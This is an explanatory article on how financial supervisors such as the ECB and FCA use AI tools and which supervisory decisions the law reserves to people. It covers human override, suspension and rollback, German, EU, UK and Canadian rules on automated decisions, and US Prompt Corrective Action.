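# AI in financial supervision: decisions reserved to people, human override, suspension and rollback

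## What supervisors decide and where AI now enters

Financial supervision is the public oversight of banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. The authorities that carry it out are called supervisors. They include the European Central Bank (ECB) for the large banks of the euro area, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for the conduct of firms in the United Kingdom, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency for national banks in the United States. Supervisors license firms, vet the people who run them, set the capital they must hold, investigate breaches and impose fines. An act of this kind, which changes or determines the legal position of a firm or a person, is called a supervisory decision. The law often gives officials discretion to choose among several lawful outcomes after weighing the case.

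Supervisors have long used software for this work, known as suptech (supervisory technology), and a growing share of it now runs on AI. Most of these systems read, sort and summarise. Some authorities have also begun to test AI agents, which use an AI model to plan steps and carry them out through software tools. How much an authority can safely leave to such a system depends on the step it takes over, because most steps in supervision only prepare a decision, while a few bind the supervised firm.

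### One bank through a year

At the start of 2025, the ECB directly supervised 113 banking groups. Through the year, each bank files reports on its capital, loans and liquidity in standard templates, and it answers further requests when the ECB wants data on a particular risk. Software checks the files for missing fields, sums that do not add up and figures that look out of line. If it flags, for example, a sharp fall in bad loans in a country where other banks report a rise, an official asks the bank to explain. The cause may well be an ordinary reporting problem, since the ECB (2026), in its annual report on supervision, attributes the persistent defects in banks' data mainly to misread reporting requirements, IT problems and human error. If the answer does not satisfy the officials, they can send an inspection team to go through the bank's credit files loan by loan.

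Up to this point nothing has changed the bank's legal position. But a dispute about data can end in a formal decision, since 7.5% of the ECB's decisions on individual institutions in 2025 concerned supervisory reporting.

The material then feeds the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP), the yearly assessment at the centre of the cycle. Officials assess the bank's business model, governance, risks to capital and liquidity, and combine the results in a score between 1 and 4. A higher score means a greater risk to the bank's viability, according to the ECB's description of the method (2025). The average for the 2025 cycle was 2.5 (ECB, *Risultati aggregati SREP 2025*, 2025). Officials also use judgement in reaching the score. In *The role of judgement in supervisory scores and additional capital requirements*, Oprica and Bobeică (2026) found that euro-area supervisors shift the weight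 of the components to take in qualitative information, which smooths the final score from year to year. A model that applied fixed weights to the same components would often produce a different score.

The score does not require the bank to do anything, but it can have consequences. In the United States, the comparable CAMELS ratings affect deposit insurance premiums and access to emergency lending from the Federal Reserve, according to a text from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks.

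For a euro-area bank, the supervisory review takes legal effect through the SREP decision. In the 2025 cycle, banks received drafts by the end of July and final decisions by the end of October (ECB, 2025). The review produces two similar-looking capital figures with different legal status. According to the ECB, the Pillar 2 requirement, which is added to the minimum for all banks, is binding, and a bank that falls short of it may face further measures. The Pillar 2 guidance is a further buffer that the ECB's *Capital* (2021) describes as a non-binding recommendation. The requirement averages about 2.1% of risk-weighted assets, which are a bank's assets counted according to their riskiness. All requirements and guidance together come to 15.6% for 2026.

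Suppose, finally, that the inspectors found the bank in breach of an earlier ECB decision about its internal model for calculating credit risk. Opening an investigation still only prepares a decision, but any penalty that follows has legal effect. The ECB handled 16 sanctioning and enforcement proceedings in 2025. Five ended in fines totalling €8,585,000, and four of those five concerned internal models for credit risk.

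Fines are rare compared with routine decisions. Of the 2,549 supervisory decisions that the ECB counts for 2025, 48.8% were "fit and proper" assessments, which check whether a proposed director or senior manager is suitable, and only 4.0% concerned the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP). Heads of the ECB's work units adopted 1,395 decisions under delegated powers. The Governing Council, the ECB's highest body, adopted the other 1,154 by not objecting to a draft from the Supervisory Board. The total includes 128 operations, such as the opening of a branch, that the ECB approved by letting the legal deadline pass without objection. If an automated system that only sorts incoming notifications ranked one last, the deadline could pass and the operation could be approved without anyone having considered it.

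### Systems that score, draft and act

A scoring model turns data into a number, a rank or a flag. The ACPR, the French supervisor of banks and insurers, has built one called Veridic, which extracts the features of life insurance products from their information documents and ranks the products by complexity. The ranking helps officials decide which products to examine first. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues describe Veridic in a report for S&P Global that draws on research up to March 2026.

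A drafting model produces text. The ECB's main example is Athena, a platform for textual analysis. Inspectors receive many documents from a bank, often in its national language. Athena translates them and can then answer a list of questions from inspectors, naming the exact sources (Hoppe, 2025, *Benefits from advanced technology infrastructure in supervision*). Inspectors can check an answer against the document, but every check uses up some of the time the tool saves.

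Agents take steps of their own, but the few examples in financial supervision have limited roles. Fernández and colleagues interviewed officials at an unnamed central bank that has deployed an internal agent for risk analysis. The agent identifies high-risk categories at supervised firms and suggests next steps to human analysts, and the time for a review fell from a week to less than a day. As described, it changes nothing outside the authority. Most early agents in supervisory workflows similarly act as reviewers that give guidance to inspectors.

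Older software robots also act, but they follow a fixed script and do not plan. European banking supervision runs more than a hundred of them, including one that helps calculate the Pillar 2 guidance. Automation therefore already supports work on banks' capital figures without using AI agents.

### What supervisors run today

The ECB has the best-documented tools. Besides Athena, Hoppe lists Navi, which maps ownership links and exposures between institutions; OSICredit, which can use machine learning to select credit files for inspectors; and Delphi, which combines market indicators with news about banks. The ECB has since added large language models to Athena and released AI assistants for data queries and document reviews.

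Heimdall, the tool for fit and proper assessments, is the one most closely tied to the bulk of formal decisions. It translates the candidate's questionnaire into English and flags possible problems against set criteria, and an official then assesses the candidate. Hoppe credits it with contributing to a fall in the average processing time from 109 days in 2023 to 97 days in 2024. This looks doubtful because banks submitted about 40% fewer cases in 2024 (1,557 against 2,573), mainly because Italy had taken most reappointments out of the procedure, and the lighter caseload could have shortened the wait without any new tool. The ECB reported an average of 113 days in 2025, when Heimdall was in wide use and there were only 7% more cases than in 2024. Harder cases may explain part of the rise, but the published times are weak evidence that Heimdall has sped up decisions.

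Hoppe writes that supervisors will remain integral to final decisions and that technology will complement their judgement. The ECB nonetheless plans to digitalise supervisory work from end to end, including decision-making procedures, through an IT project running from 2026 to 2028. It also wants to cut the time for the simplest approvals of changes to a bank's own funds (its capital) to two weeks. Own funds and fit and proper cases together made up 60% of its decisions in 2025. The pressure to automate is therefore strongest for frequent, mostly routine decisions rather than contested fines.

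The FCA in London is embedding AI across supervision and enforcement, according to the PYMNTS trade-press article *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up*. Its workload gives it a reason to, since it already regulates the conduct of roughly 35,500 firms and is preparing to supervise about 60,000 more businesses for anti-money-laundering compliance.

Elsewhere the tools tend to be narrower. The Bank of Thailand uses AI to analyse the minutes of banks' board meetings for signs of non-compliance, one of several cases that Bains, Conde and colleagues (2025) collected for the International Monetary Fund in *AI Projects in Financial Supervisory Authorities*. Fernández and colleagues report that CONSOB, the Italian securities regulator, uses a tool to look for misleading sustainability claims in green bond documents, and that the tool cut the analysis from four hours to ten minutes. The Bank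 of Portugal offers the public a virtual assistant for questions about retail banking products, but its answers do not change anyone's legal position.

### How many supervisors use AI

Estimates of AI use run from 2% to about three quarters, mostly because the surveys asked different questions. The low figure counts only broad use of generative AI, which produces text or code. In a survey of 148 supervisors that the Cambridge SupTech Lab and the firm Digital Transformation Solutions published in December 2025, 2%, or about three authorities, reported sustained deployment. Another 16% reported limited deployment and 16% pilots, while 30% were exploring the technology and 36% considered it not yet applicable to their work. Among financial firms, 30% claimed full deployment and 43% use in particular teams or workflows, according to Fernández and colleagues, whose research included a survey of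 174 private-sector institutions. The supervisors' category, "sustained deployment with continuous improvement", is a stricter test than the firms' "fully deployed", so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference in wording is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The high figure counts any use of AI. *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* shows that only 25.7% of 35 institutions reported no use of AI in the 2026 round of a benchmark by the trade publication Central Banking. A year earlier, just 24.2% had reported using it, in a round that had 33 respondents according to the publication's *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation*. The number reporting use therefore rose from about 8 to 26. Because the samples are small and possibly include different institutions, the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Bains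 and colleagues cite a separate 2025 stocktake that found 32 of 42 authorities experimenting with, using or developing generative AI tools.

Figures on supervisors' use of AI agents conflict. Fernández and colleagues found only a handful of supervisors prototyping and testing low-risk applications. They also cite a study by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which around 28% of supervisors reported some use of agentic AI, including pilots. The term "agent" is used loosely, and some respondents may apply it to assistants that only answer questions.

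The comparison between rich and poor countries also needs care, because its source describes the same figures in two ways. CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, a brief from a body that promotes access to finance for poor people, first says that 85% of authorities in advanced economies and 53% in emerging markets and developing economies use AI-powered suptech, but later gives the same percentages for suptech of any kind. The second reading is far more plausible, because only 30% of the 120 emerging-market authorities in the 2025 survey were piloting AI tools or deploying them on a limited basis, up from 17% in 2024.

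For suptech in general, Bains and colleagues report 79% against 54% in 2023 and 75% against 58% in 2024. The gap seems to have narrowed and then widened again, but the sample changed a great deal. Bains and colleagues count 64 responding authorities for 2023 and 164 for 2024, while Cambridge SupTech Lab's *State of SupTech Report 2024* gives 139 for 2024. A World Bank survey of 27 authorities, also reported by CGAP, found that none of the African authorities in it had yet used AI in core supervision.

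### Override, suspension and rollback

Officials can ignore a score or draft they distrust, but an agent with power to act needs stronger controls. The ECB already lets banks confirm online that they have remedied a minor finding, so that officials can close it faster. A hypothetical authority might go further and let an agent read the bank's evidence and close such findings itself. The agent would work under a mandate, a written and technically enforced list of what it may do, which data it may use, what limits apply and when it must ask. For a more serious finding, it would need approval, which is a person's consent before the act takes effect. Changing a capital requirement would be a reserved decision, one that only an authorised person may take, whatever the system recommends.

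An official notices that the agent has closed a finding about loan valuations because the bank uploaded a new policy document, though nobody at the bank has applied the policy yet. She reopens the finding. This is an override, which means that a person replaces or cancels a system's output or action. "Sovereign override" is a descriptive label, not a legal term, for the same power when the public authority holds it over every system it uses, including those it buys from outside.

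She then searches the records and finds forty closures with the same flaw, all made after a recent software update. Correcting them one by one would not help much while the agent keeps closing others. The authority has a suspension trigger, a condition set in advance under which the system must stop acting in whole or in part. Here the trigger is five wrong closures in a month. The agent can no longer close findings, but it may still read and sort the evidence. The fallback is for officials to close findings by hand again.

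The forty closures still stand, and removing them requires a rollback, which means restoring the position before the system acted. Technicians can reinstall the earlier software quickly, but reopening the records and informing the banks takes longer. If officials have meanwhile lowered one bank's capital requirement, partly because the finding appeared closed, reinstalling the software and correcting the record will not change that decision. The authority must amend or revoke it by a further legal act, and the law may protect a bank that has relied on it in good faith.

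## Which decisions must be taken by a person

EU law contains no list of supervisory decisions that only a person may take. A supervisor would have to compile one from rules that mostly predate today's AI and were written for other purposes. Some limit how far an authority may delegate its discretion. Others entitle the affected party to a hearing and a reasoned answer, or protect individuals from fully automated decisions. Not all of these rules protect the same parties; a rejected bank director, for example, can rely on data protection law, but the bank cannot.

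### Handing discretion to someone else

The EU's basic limit on delegation comes from *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment about a scheme to even out scrap metal prices. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, had left private-law bodies to run the scheme. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it supervises, but not a wide discretion, because the delegate's choices would then replace those of the institution that the treaty made responsible. An outside body could therefore calculate a levy from fixed criteria, but it could not decide which of two conflicting policy aims should give way.

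The doctrine has since weakened, as Simoncini (2025) argues in *Eroding Meroni*, both in practice, as EU agencies took on a larger part in regulation, and in the case law. In one case, the United Kingdom challenged the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to intervene in markets when their orderly functioning or the stability of the financial system is under threat. The Court upheld the power. An article in Luiss Open explains that the Court accepted a margin of discretion because legislation constrained ESMA's powers and the courts could review their use.

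Whether *Meroni* applies to software is an open question. The case concerned delegation to another body, whereas software cannot hold powers and its output remains the authority's own act, like a sum done on a calculator. But the Court objected to the replacement of the responsible institution's choices, which software can also cause. For example, a model might set capital requirements by weighing a bank's governance against its lending risks, using weights that it learned from past decisions and that no official chose. The supervisor would sign the result, but the trade-off would come from the model. If an outside vendor had trained the model, the choice would partly have moved to a private firm, which is close to the facts of the 1958 case. In a volume edited by Hofmann and Pflücke (2024), Herwig Hofmann calls automated decision-making "cyber delegation" and discusses it together with the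 limits on delegating discretion.

The wider reading fits the reason behind the doctrine better, though the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on it. Even if that reading prevailed, the softened doctrine would still allow automation, provided that legislation closely defined the system's powers and there was effective review by the courts. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based Automation*, derive a similar condition from the general principles of EU public law, that a legal basis must set out in some detail what the system can do. The EU's AI Act hardly provides that detail for a supervisor. *European Union* (2026), a chapter in the Italian Journal of Public Law, treats the act as the legal basis on which EU institutions use AI, but adds that it does not expressly concern the exercise of public powers through algorithms. A statute this general cannot settle which capital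 decisions a particular agent may take.

A simpler obstacle is that, under the ECB's rules, only the Governing Council or the head of a work unit can adopt a decision, and an AI agent is neither. The rules ensure that people formally make each decision, but do much less to ensure that they give it attention, since the Governing Council can adopt drafts by not objecting and need not discuss each one.

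### Germany's section 35a

Germany limits automated discretion by statute. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, as reproduced online in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue an administrative act without any human involvement only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. Discretion is the authority's choice of outcome, such as whether to impose a measure at all. A margin of appreciation applies earlier, when the authority judges whether the facts meet an open legal term, and courts respect that judgement within limits. The statute applies to federal authorities, including the financial supervisor BaFin.

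The German legislature, not the administration, chooses which procedures are suitable for full automation, and it has chosen few so far. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, name broadcasting fee notices and motor vehicle registration as practical examples, both of which depend on a few fixed facts.

Discretion is an awkward test for which decisions need a person, however. Some legal terms, such as "prevailing public interest", leave the authority no free choice of outcome, and courts can fully review how it applies them. Read literally, section 35a would let software apply such a term, even though doing so involves weighing interests, which algorithms cannot do according to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer. That assessment fits the deterministic programs that German authorities mainly use. A language model can produce a plausible weighing of almost anything, which makes the gap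 in the wording more serious. The gap could extend to decisions on whether a proposed director is reliable.

Full automation may also be lawful where a statute grants discretion but little of it is left, either because internal guidelines already prescribe how officials must use it or because the facts allow only one lawful outcome. A supervisor could therefore widen the scope for automation by writing tighter guidelines, but its officials would have less freedom to respond to an unusual bank.

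Other German legislation is looser. The tax code permits fully automated assessments unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 does not ban the automation of discretionary decisions, but it requires regular checks that the algorithms are appropriate, objective and cost-effective, and requires authorities to offer advice and hearings offline.

According to scholars cited by Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, an act that breaches section 35a is normally unlawful but remains valid until someone revokes or annuls it. However, the act may be void if the software exercised discretion that the law reserves to officials.

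Section 35a applies only to full automation, and German law does little to restrict software that recommends decisions to officials. Officials may come to accept the recommendations uncritically and so stop using the discretion the law gives them. The authority would still comply with the wording of the section even if an official confirmed two hundred recommendations in an afternoon.

### The duty to hear and to give reasons

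Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees good administration to companies as well as individuals. Before the ECB adopts a decision that would adversely affect a bank, it must let the bank comment on the facts and the legal grounds. The bank normally has two weeks, but only three working days if the ECB intends to withdraw the bank's licence. If an urgent decision is necessary to prevent significant damage to the financial system, the ECB may decide first and hear the bank afterwards, except when it imposes a fine. The bank can also see its file, apart from confidential material, and the ECB must give reasons for its decision. The courts generally annul a decision that breached the right to be heard, unless the outcome would have been substantially the same without the breach.

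None of these rules mentions a human decision-maker. The argument for having one is that a hearing is meant to give the party a real chance of changing the outcome. Suppose a bank's reports show a sharp rise in lending to one borrower, and the bank replies that it has sold the loans and the sale will settle next week. Someone has to judge whether this is credible and whether it affects the capital requirement, and perhaps ask for the contract. A system that reads only the fields of a reporting template would make the hearing a formality. Under German law, an authority that automates its acts must still consider relevant facts the party provides that the automated process would miss.

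A language model can read the bank's reply, so the duty to hear the bank does not in principle rule out AI. But the most useful replies are often ones nobody foresaw when designing and testing the system, and its past accuracy is weak evidence of how it will handle them.

The duty to give reasons is harder to satisfy. Azzutti and Magalhães Batista, in *Challenges for AI-Enhanced Banking Supervision*, argue that it allows banks to understand and contest a decision and courts to review it. The stated reasons serve this purpose only if they are the ones that led to the decision. A language model can write a fluent justification for a capital requirement that another model has calculated. If that justification does not match the factors that determined the requirement, the bank will contest the wrong point and the court will review the wrong point.

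Azzutti and Magalhães Batista propose classifying the ECB's AI systems by scope of application, type of data, level of autonomy and degree of opacity. Tools that collect or organise data would face light requirements. Systems that recommend decisions would need impact assessments, transparency and a human in the loop. The ECB would not be allowed to use systems that its staff cannot meaningfully control or understand. The proposal would help to exclude unsuitable systems, but it does not settle which decisions to reserve for people, because even a simple formula that everyone understands could be the wrong way to decide whether to withdraw a licence.

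### Individuals, scores and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects for them. Exceptions apply, such as where a law authorises the automated decision and sets safeguards. Article 24 of Regulation 2018/1725 is the parallel provision for EU institutions, including the ECB. Both provisions cover only natural persons, so they matter when a supervisor rejects a proposed director or fines a manager, but they do not protect a bank against an automated capital requirement.

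The rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. It would offer little protection if any human click were enough to avoid it, so data protection authorities look at what the person does. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's public-sector innovation office and a law firm, calls for timely, meaningful and competent review. The Dutch data protection authority wants human assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist on human intervention for the EU institutions (EDPS, 2026) recommends more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where the risk to individuals is high, and accepts lighter forms where it is low.

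The Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, holding that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated individual decision if a bank draws strongly on the score when it accepts or rejects a customer. Schufa is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to banks and landlords. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and Schufa argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank took the decision. If Schufa were right, there would be a gap in protection, because Schufa knew how the score came about but would not have to explain it to the applicant, while the bank would not have the information to do so.

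The same reasoning could apply within a supervisor. If ECB officials rejected almost every proposed director who received a certain flag from Heimdall, the fit and proper tool, without examining the case further, a court might treat the flag as the decision. The court would have to extend the ruling slightly, because Schufa and the bank were separate organisations, but the candidate would need the same protection.

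Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite a commentator who thinks the ruling could weaken legal protection by making the test less certain. It is fairly easy to establish whether a human took part in a decision, but hard to prove that a score influenced them. A rejected candidate would need to know how often officials depart from the tool's flags, and only the supervisor has those figures.

The United Kingdom has moved towards permitting automated decisions. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which define a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". An organisation may now make significant decisions about people in this way on wider grounds than before, provided that it informs them, lets them comment on and contest the decision, and offers human intervention on request. Stricter conditions still apply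 to decisions that rely on especially sensitive data, such as health data. Later regulations may define "meaningful" involvement, according to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton.

Data protection law therefore gives the FCA a weaker reason than the ECB to reserve a decision to a person. An automated refusal to approve a senior manager could comply with that law as long as a person reviewed the case when the manager objected. But the manager would not have the post while waiting for the review, and the review would help only those who asked for it.

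### How Canada codifies the list

Canada's federal government has turned such considerations into a scoring procedure. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, makes human involvement depend on a system's expected impact. It covers systems that make administrative decisions, or help an official make them, where an administrative decision is one that affects legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive calls those affected "clients" and includes businesses among them. It therefore reaches further than the GDPR in financial supervision, where most of the parties are firms.

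The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out which tools the directive covers. These include a tool that estimates the probability of fraud in a transaction and one that summarises a client's file for the official who decides on eligibility. The guide excludes clerical checks for empty fields, calculations with published formulas, and checks against fixed legal criteria such as a minimum age. Like section 35a, it distinguishes between applying a clear rule and using judgement. It also counts launching an investigation into an individual's conduct as an administrative decision, although in financial supervision this step usually only prepares for one.

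A department with a system in scope has to complete a questionnaire, which the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures that reduce the risk, worth up to 77. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for these measures, it may deduct 15% from its risk score. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, then determines the impact level:

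| Level | Score | Expected impact | Typical reversibility | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | Reversible and brief | None required for the decision |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | Likely reversible, short-term | None required for the decision |
| III | 51–75% | High | Difficult to reverse, ongoing | A human makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A human makes the final decision |

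The human roles come from the 2023 text of the directive, which the government amended in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The government's current description of the questionnaire confirms that human involvement still increases with the level. Under the 2023 text, a Level III system also needed approval from the head of the department before it could operate, and a Level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board.

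The procedure is open and repeatable, but the scoring can produce odd results. A system with 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, is at Level III. If the department scores 62 points for its protective measures, the deduction lowers the risk score to 76.5, or 45%. This moves the system to Level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. Good audit trails and consultations can therefore remove that requirement, even though they do not make the decision any less serious for the client. The weights are also questionable, because the single question on the type of decision is worth at most 8 points and the questions on data up to 55. A system that withdraws bank licences could therefore get a modest score because it uses little personal information. Departments that do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so a lack of knowledge about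 a risk lowers the total.

It is also unclear how far the directive applies to Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI. The *OSFI-FCAC Risk Report*, produced jointly by OSFI and the consumer agency FCAC, mentions the directive as one of several federal guidelines relevant to AI in finance, but this does not establish that OSFI's internal systems have to comply.

### Six decisions compared

A supervisor can prevent points from offsetting one another by separately applying four tests that follow from the rules above: how much discretion the decision involves, how it affects rights, whether the authority can reverse it, and whether the authority must hear the party and give reasons. A person should take any binding decision that involves real discretion or requires a prior hearing. Whether the authority can reverse the decision should affect how senior that person is and how closely they examine the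 case.

| Decision | Discretion | Effect on rights | Reversibility | Hearing and reasons | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-filing reminder | None if the deadline is fixed | None, since the duty to file already exists | Easy | Not required | The system may act alone |
| Information request | Some, over what to ask | Binding only if compulsory | Partial, as the bank cannot recover the work | Required only for a binding decision | The system for standard requests, a person for compulsory ones |
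| Refusal of a director | Considerable judgement | Severe for the candidate | Poor, as the post may be gone | Required | A person |
| Capital add-on | Wide | Binding on the bank | Partial, as the bank may already have cut lending | Required | A person |
| Fine | Wide, over whether and how much | Severe | Partial, as repayment does not repair a reputation | Required, with the hearing always beforehand | A person |
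| Licence withdrawal | Usually some | Ends the business | Very poor, as customers leave | Required, with a short deadline | A person at a senior level |

The law settles only part of the last column. EU data protection law bars solely automated decisions to refuse a director or fine an individual, unless an exception applies. Section 35a prevents BaFin from fully automating a capital add-on or licence withdrawal wherever the underlying power leaves it a choice. The ECB's rules on competence require people to adopt its decisions, at least formally, and the duties to hear those affected and give reasons are also binding. But the conclusion that an official must personally weigh every add-on, fine or withdrawal is a judgement about what makes those duties effective. The entries for reminders and information requests are also judgements, as is the entry for refusing a director in the United Kingdom,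 as far as data protection law is concerned.

Small changes in the law or the facts can move a decision to another row. A reminder is no longer harmless if it also triggers a late fee. If a statute requires the supervisor to withdraw a licence on a fixed date after a specified event, the supervisor has no discretion, which removes much of the reason for reserving the decision for a person. An informal information request doesn't need an official if it only repeats last quarter's template, but an agent that can write new questions could impose weeks of work on a hundred banks overnight.

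The tests overlook the harm that a wrong approval can do. It can put an unsuitable person in charge of a bank and harm depositors, who took no part in the procedure and will probably never learn of the mistake. The bank whose candidate is approved loses no rights and has no reason to ask for a hearing or go to court. By these tests alone, a supervisor might therefore reserve refusals to officials and let an agent approve everyone else. The savings would be large, because fit and proper assessments make up almost half of the ECB's decisions. But assessing suitability takes the same judgement whether the candidate is approved or refused, so approvals should stay with a person too, except perhaps for simple reappointments where nothing has changed.

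### Does a reserved decision become a better one?

Reserving a decision to a person does not ensure that the person decides well. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions, and Chambers reports that they did not realise this. This is a small sample from another field, but a busy supervisor could make the same mistake. Its officials might sign whatever the system proposes, and their signatures would then mainly protect the authority against complaints. A well-tested model might also treat similar banks more consistently than officials do. On this view, a supervisor should compare the error rates of officials and the model, and assign each decision to whichever makes fewer mistakes.

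That advice is good for vehicle registrations but much less helpful for capital requirements, because there is no correct figure against which to count errors. Banks seldom fail, and a higher requirement itself makes failure less likely, so even years later nobody can say with confidence whether an add-on of 2% was better than one of 1.5%. The choice reflects how much lending a society will give up for greater safety, and people can reasonably expect someone to answer for it.

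Accountability alone does not require a person to decide every case. Canada's directive makes a senior official responsible for each system, including those that decide without human involvement, and a parliament could question that official about a thousand automated decisions. Judicial review provides a better argument for requiring a person. When EU courts review the ECB's complex assessments, they normally check whether it examined the relevant circumstances carefully and impartially, heard the bank and gave adequate reasons, rather than substituting their own assessment. This review is the bank's main protection against a bad use of discretion, and it presupposes that someone considered the case. If a model produced the figure and an official merely passed it on, the court may find a complete file and still be unable to tell why the bank's objections failed.

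The argument from judicial review therefore also counts against an official who signs without looking. A useful list states what the person must do, such as read the bank's reply and record why it did or did not change the outcome. A supervisor can collect its own evidence of how often reviewers catch a system's errors. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments document each human override and use the records to find and correct problems. If a supervisor's officials followed the system's recommendation in 500 cases out of 500, the system might be excellent, or the officials might have stopped making their own judgements. The supervisor would have to reopen a sample of the cases to find out. In the EU, a rejected candidate could also cite that record as evidence that the recommendation was the real decision.

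## Decisions that statutes make automatic

The case for reserving grave decisions for officials depends on officials making them in time. US officials often waited too long in the 1980s, so in 1991 Congress tied fixed duties to a bank's capital ratios. This scheme, Prompt Corrective Action, is the strongest counterexample to the tests for reserved decisions, because it covers closing a bank, the gravest step a supervisor can take, and Congress designed it to leave officials less choice.

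### Forbearance in the 1980s

A supervisor shows forbearance when it holds back from measures it could take against a weak bank, hoping the bank will recover. From 1980 to 1994, 1,617 US banks and 1,295 savings and loan institutions closed or received financial assistance. Resolving them cost $197.6 billion, according to *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), a report by the internal watchdogs (Offices of Inspector General) of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits.

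Delay is expensive because deposit insurance changes what a failing bank's owners stand to lose. If a bank with almost no capital left puts insured deposits into risky property loans, the owners keep the gain if the loans pay off, but the insurance fund bears most of the loss if they go bad. The longer the bank stays open, the more of these loans it can make.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 72 banks that had trouble meeting their capital minimums. Regulators preferred to persuade banks than to compel them, and in several cases they knew the cause of a bank's problems but did not get it corrected. GAO proposed "tripwires" that would force regulators to act. The regulators replied that they needed discretion to consider each bank's circumstances, and doubted that anyone could measure the quality of management.

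The Treasury also recommended fixed sanctions, even though it found it difficult, if not impossible, to determine whether regulators had delayed inappropriately. Many of the failures had broad economic causes that earlier action would not have removed.

### From a capital ratio to a closure

The scheme, still in Title 12 of the U.S. Code, sorts banks into five categories. Regulators set most of the thresholds, but Congress required the one for the lowest category to be at least 2% tangible equity to total assets. Tangible equity is roughly the owners' capital without intangible items such as goodwill. The risk-based ratios divide total capital or Tier 1 capital, which consists mainly of tangible equity, by risk-weighted assets. The leverage ratio divides Tier 1 capital by average total assets.

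These thresholds applied during the crisis that began in 2007:

| Category | Total risk-based capital | Tier 1 risk-based capital | Leverage | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | No deposits through brokers without a waiver |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | No dividends, limits on growth, a plan to restore capital |
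| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Limits on executives' pay and at least one further measure |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less, whatever the other ratios | – | – | Normally a receiver within 90 days |

Regulators have since raised the Tier 1 thresholds and added a ratio for common equity, but the five steps remain.

A bank falls into a lower capital category if it misses even one required ratio. A bank with 9% total capital and 6% Tier 1 capital is still undercapitalised if its leverage ratio is 3.5%. It must then stop paying dividends and, until the regulator accepts a recovery plan, keep its average assets from growing. The law imposes these duties without a decision by any official. The bank generally has 45 days to submit the plan, and the regulator generally has 60 days to act on it. An official must still judge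 whether the plan's assumptions are realistic.

If the bank falls to the next category, or fails to submit an acceptable plan, the regulator must take at least one measure from a list. It can, for example, order the bank to sell new shares, replace its directors or give up a risky activity. The law presumes that the regulator will take some of these measures, including requiring a sale of shares or a merger, unless it determines that they would not help limit losses to the insurance fund.

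Once a bank is critically undercapitalised, the regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who winds it up, or, with the FDIC's agreement, a conservator, who runs it. The regulator may take another course only if the FDIC agrees and it documents why that would work better. This exception lapses after a further 90 days unless the regulator makes a new determination. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised, on average, in the calendar quarter beginning 270 days after it entered the category, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The only exception is for a bank that has positive net worth, is keeping to its plan, has sound earnings and is reducing its share of bad loans, and that the heads of both agencies certify is viable.

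A person therefore still closes the bank. Congress changed the default, so officials must now give written reasons and get a second agency's consent to keep the bank open.

Congress treated judgements about a bank differently from capital ratios. A regulator that finds a bank in an unsafe or unsound condition may treat it more strictly than its capital alone would require, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The regulator cannot use this power to place the bank in the lowest capital category. In the parallel scheme for credit unions, the U.S. Code forbids the supervisor's board from delegating such a downgrade. The credit union law therefore makes some consequences automatic but reserves to the board the assessment that most resembles an AI model's output.

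### Did the triggers limit losses?

The triggers largely ended delay at the lowest capital level. The Offices of Inspector General found that between January 2006 and March 2010, regulators closed 105 of 117 critically undercapitalised institutions within 90 days and the other 12 within 129 days. Institutions also had more capital left when they closed. Their median equity one quarter before failure was 1.76% of assets, compared with minus 1.03% for those that failed between 1980 and 1994.

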